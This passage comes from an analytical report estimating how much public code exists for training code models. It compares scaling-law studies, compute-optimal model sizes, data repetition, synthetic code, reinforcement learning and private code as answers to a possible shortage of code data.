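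Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in an update also called *Will we run out of data?*, raised the estimate for all public text to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than curated collections, which multiplied the estimate by five. They had also found that models could usefully train on the same data several times, which multiplied it by another two to five.

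The update does not estimate code separately, so it cannot show when code will run out. Multiplying v3's token count by the same factor of two to five, to account for repeated training on the same data, gives 10 to 25 trillion tokens, or 3 to 8% of the 300 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that web text would grow by at most 10% a year, compared with about 30% for public code. But the largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If code keeps the same share of those sets, demand for code will also outgrow supply.

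In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecast that public text could run out before 2027 but that a lack of data probably wouldn't stop models from scaling up before 2030. The main reasons were that models could also train on generated data and on data other than text, such as images and video.

### How much code a model needs

Researchers estimate a model's need for data by training many small models and fitting a formula to the results. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens each, using a rebalanced version of OpenCoder's corpus. They then measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next token, on 6.3 million tokens of private production code. One of their two fitted formulas has the same form as DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law from 2022:

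Loss = 0.2193 + 534.374 / N^0.4853 + 76.0743 / D^0.2983

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Doubling the model's size shrinks the second term by 29%, but doubling the data shrinks the third by only 19%, so keeping the two terms in balance takes a lot of data. Luo and colleagues think this is because code is repetitive, so a model soon learns the common patterns and then needs far more code to learn anything new.

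The second formula, Farseer, lets the benefit of extra data depend on model size. It fitted the 117 runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%.

Luo and colleagues then tested both formulas on three larger runs, each with a budget of 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic unit of computation). With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split between model size and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss.

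| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Measured loss | Chinchilla-form prediction | Farseer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

The usual recommendation for ordinary text is 20 tokens per parameter, and Farseer's prediction for code was 150. The run at 150 did best, although its loss was only 1.2% lower than that of the run at 20. This is fairly good evidence that code needs more data than text, but three runs are too few to locate the optimum precisely. Both formulas also predicted that the run at 424 would beat the run at 20, but it did worse. The formulas may therefore exaggerate the value of more data when there is already a lot per parameter.

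Luo and colleagues suggest that a shortage of good code is the main reason most prominent code models have 32 billion parameters or fewer. They also mention that small models respond faster, which matters for code completion.

### A second study with different exponents

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, conclude that adding data improves a code model more than making the model larger. This is evidence against scarcity, although it may seem to support it.

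For a mixture of seven programming languages, they fitted an exponent of 0.6859 for data and 0.2186 for model size. With these exponents, doubling the data would shrink the data term by 38%, twice as much as in Luo and colleagues' formula. If each extra token helps that much, a developer needs fewer of them. With ten times the computation, the compute-optimal amount of data would grow only 1.7-fold, compared with 4.2-fold under Luo and colleagues' exponents.

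The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- Luo and colleagues trained every model on a mixture of languages from GitHub. For their main set of 420 runs, Yang and colleagues trained each model on one language, with at most 64 billion tokens.
- Much of Yang and colleagues' data was parallel code, in which the same program appears in Python and in other languages. Ordinary GitHub code is rarely like this.
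- The exponents above come from losses on writing and translating code, while Luo and colleagues measured how well models predicted existing code.

Yang and colleagues also found large differences between languages, which a single formula for all code hides. Python gained the most from both larger models and more data, while Rust gained much less.

Luo and colleagues used ordinary GitHub code and compared different splits of the same budget, so their results deserve more weight in estimating how much training public code can support.

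### What 4.9 trillion tokens could train

Luo and colleagues' Chinchilla-form formula gives a rough idea of the largest code-only model that v3 could train efficiently. At the compute-optimal split, a 1% larger model lowers the loss by as much as 1% more data would. This happens when

0.4853 × 534.374 / N^0.4853 = 0.2983 × 76.0743 / D^0.2983

With 4.9 trillion tokens, the right side is about 0.0037, so N is about 9.6 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 9.6 billion × 4.9 trillion, or 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for four passes through v3, treating each pass as new data, and for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

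| | One pass through v3 | Four passes, each counted as new | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4.9 trillion | 19.6 trillion | 186 trillion |
| Parameters | 9.6 billion | 22 billion | 89 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 510 | 870 | 2,100 |
| Computation (FLOP) | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |

These runs would be small by current standards. The first model Epoch AI estimates to have used over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs in late 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 7,000 times as much as the single pass through v3. A code-only run of even 10²⁶ FLOP would need 38 times as many tokens as v3 contains.

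These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The 4.9 trillion tokens are 38 times the most that any of the 117 models was trained on, and the single pass would use 50 times the computation of the three test runs. The Chinchilla-form predictions for those runs were also 1.7 to 3.5% too high, a larger error than the differences between them. Farseer was more accurate and gives an even smaller model for v3, about 6.5 billion parameters. But the poor result at 424 tokens per parameter suggests that the true optimum could be a larger model trained on less data.

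A developer can also lower the loss by training a larger model than the formula recommends, but with diminishing returns. Under the Chinchilla-form formula, even an infinitely large model trained on v3 would only match the loss of a compute-optimal one with 13 times the computation and five times the data. Villalobos and colleagues put the equivalent limit for ordinary text higher, at around 100 times the computation.

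### How much code developers use

Developers have been training on trillions of tokens of code since at least 2024. Lozhkov and colleagues trained the largest StarCoder2 model on 4.3 trillion tokens, making nearly five passes through its data. Alibaba's Qwen team reported 5.5 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-Coder in 2024 and 7.5 trillion for Qwen3-Coder in 2025. About 70% of each was code, or roughly 3.9 trillion and 5.3 trillion tokens.

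Qwen3-Coder therefore used slightly more code than v3 contains. However, the Qwen team didn't report how many of those tokens were unique, and an older model produced some of them by cleaning up and rewriting poor-quality data.

These models also suggest that scarce data hasn't kept code models small, though it probably makes large ones less efficient to train. By the Chinchilla-form formula, a code-only model with 32 billion parameters would need about 35 trillion tokens. The largest Qwen2.5-Coder model has 32 billion parameters and trained on less than a sixth of that many tokens. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, although it uses only 35 billion for any one token. The Qwen team evidently thought larger models were worth building anyway, and Luo and colleagues themselves cite Qwen3-Coder as an example of what a larger model can gain.

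### Repeating the data

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same code several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new data. After that, the benefit of each pass fell quickly. According to Villalobos and colleagues, repetition could increase the effective size of a dataset by at most 3 to 15 times. They capped their own estimate at five times because going further would waste too much computation.

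Most of this evidence comes from ordinary text. In a later experiment on code, Yang and colleagues measured the loss on one programming language after two passes through 64 billion tokens of it, and compared that with the loss after a single pass through the same code plus 64 billion tokens of another language. For six of the seven languages, adding a second language worked better than repeating the first. Java improved the most, with C# lowering its loss by about 20%, but that number is doubtful because the paper's text and results table give different losses for two passes through Java. Python was the exception, because repeating it worked slightly better than adding any other language except Java.

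This suggests that a developer who is short of code in one language should try adding code from related languages before training on the same code a second time. It doesn't show how much worse repeated code is than new code, because Yang and colleagues didn't include a run with 128 billion tokens of new code in the same language.

Repetition also helps only once. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year and supply grows by 30%, a fivefold gain lasts less than three years.

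### Mixing in ordinary text

There is far more ordinary text than code, so Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 runs with two mixtures, one with 30% text and one with 70%. They compared models trained on the same amount of code, so the models trained on mixtures had extra text as well.

Text helped only the smallest models. For a model with 32 million parameters, the 30% mixture gave a lower loss than pure code until there were almost 300 tokens of code per parameter. At 940 million parameters, pure code was better at every ratio. The case for adding text is even weaker because the 32-million result was extrapolated from fitted curves, and the smallest model actually trained had about 200 million parameters.

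But the test measured only how well models predict code. A coding assistant also has to understand requests in English and explain its work, and it needs ordinary text to learn this. Most coding products therefore need text in their training data, even though it seems to be a poor substitute for code.

### Generated code

Models can produce code in huge quantities. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models were generating around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. At that rate, they would take seven weeks to produce as many tokens as v3 contains, although most of their output was presumably not code.

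It is harder to tell whether such code teaches a new model anything. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of the original human data, but keeping human data in the mixture reduces the problem. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered coding one of the few areas where generated data had reliably improved models. Unlike with essays, developers can run generated code and discard what fails.

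Another option is to translate existing programs into other languages. Yang and colleagues trained models on a trillion tokens, mostly matching programs in seven languages. They either shuffled the programs or placed each one next to its translation. With 7 billion parameters, the model trained on pairs solved 33.8% of a set of programming problems in five languages, compared with 32.5% for the model trained on shuffled programs. The whole gain came from Java, where the score rose from 14.6% to 32.3%, while the average across the other four languages fell from 36.9% to 34.2%. Pairing programs with their translations therefore looks useful for particular languages, but not as a general way to get more from the same code.

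### Practice on tasks with tests

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Programming suits this method because tests can check many solutions automatically. A single repository can supply many tasks, and a model can attempt each one many times, so the amount of training no longer depends directly on how much code people have published.

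Public code is still useful as a source of tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes how companies build training environments from real software, for example by asking a model to recreate an existing program. One of these companies, Mechanize, is co-led by Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote Epoch's forecasts.

Forethought argues that a shortage of good internet data held back AI progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. This is plausible, but nobody has measured whether more data would have sped up progress.

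Reinforcement learning also takes extra computation to generate attempts, run the environment and sometimes have another model judge the results, according to Epoch AI. Forethought says skills learned this way still seem to transfer poorly to different tasks, so developers may need to build environments for each kind of work. Ordinary training on public code is probably still the cheapest way to teach a model about thousands of libraries and less common programming languages. Models perform worse in some languages than others, which Epoch AI attributes to differences in the amount of public code.

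### Private code and user data

Private code could be a large additional source, since most activity on GitHub is private. But it belongs to many owners, and most companies have good reasons to keep it secret. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that AI developers would use private data such as instant messages on a large scale, partly because of similar ownership and legal problems.

Records of people at work may be more valuable than finished private code. A public repository usually contains the code a programmer kept, but it contains much less about how they found a bug or why they rejected another design. Companies that run coding assistants can see some of this when users correct a model or reject its suggestions, and can train on it if their terms allow. They can also pay experts to demonstrate tasks. Forethought thinks ordinary coding data is abundant but examples of good research judgement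 are scarce, and suggests recording researchers' screens to collect more.
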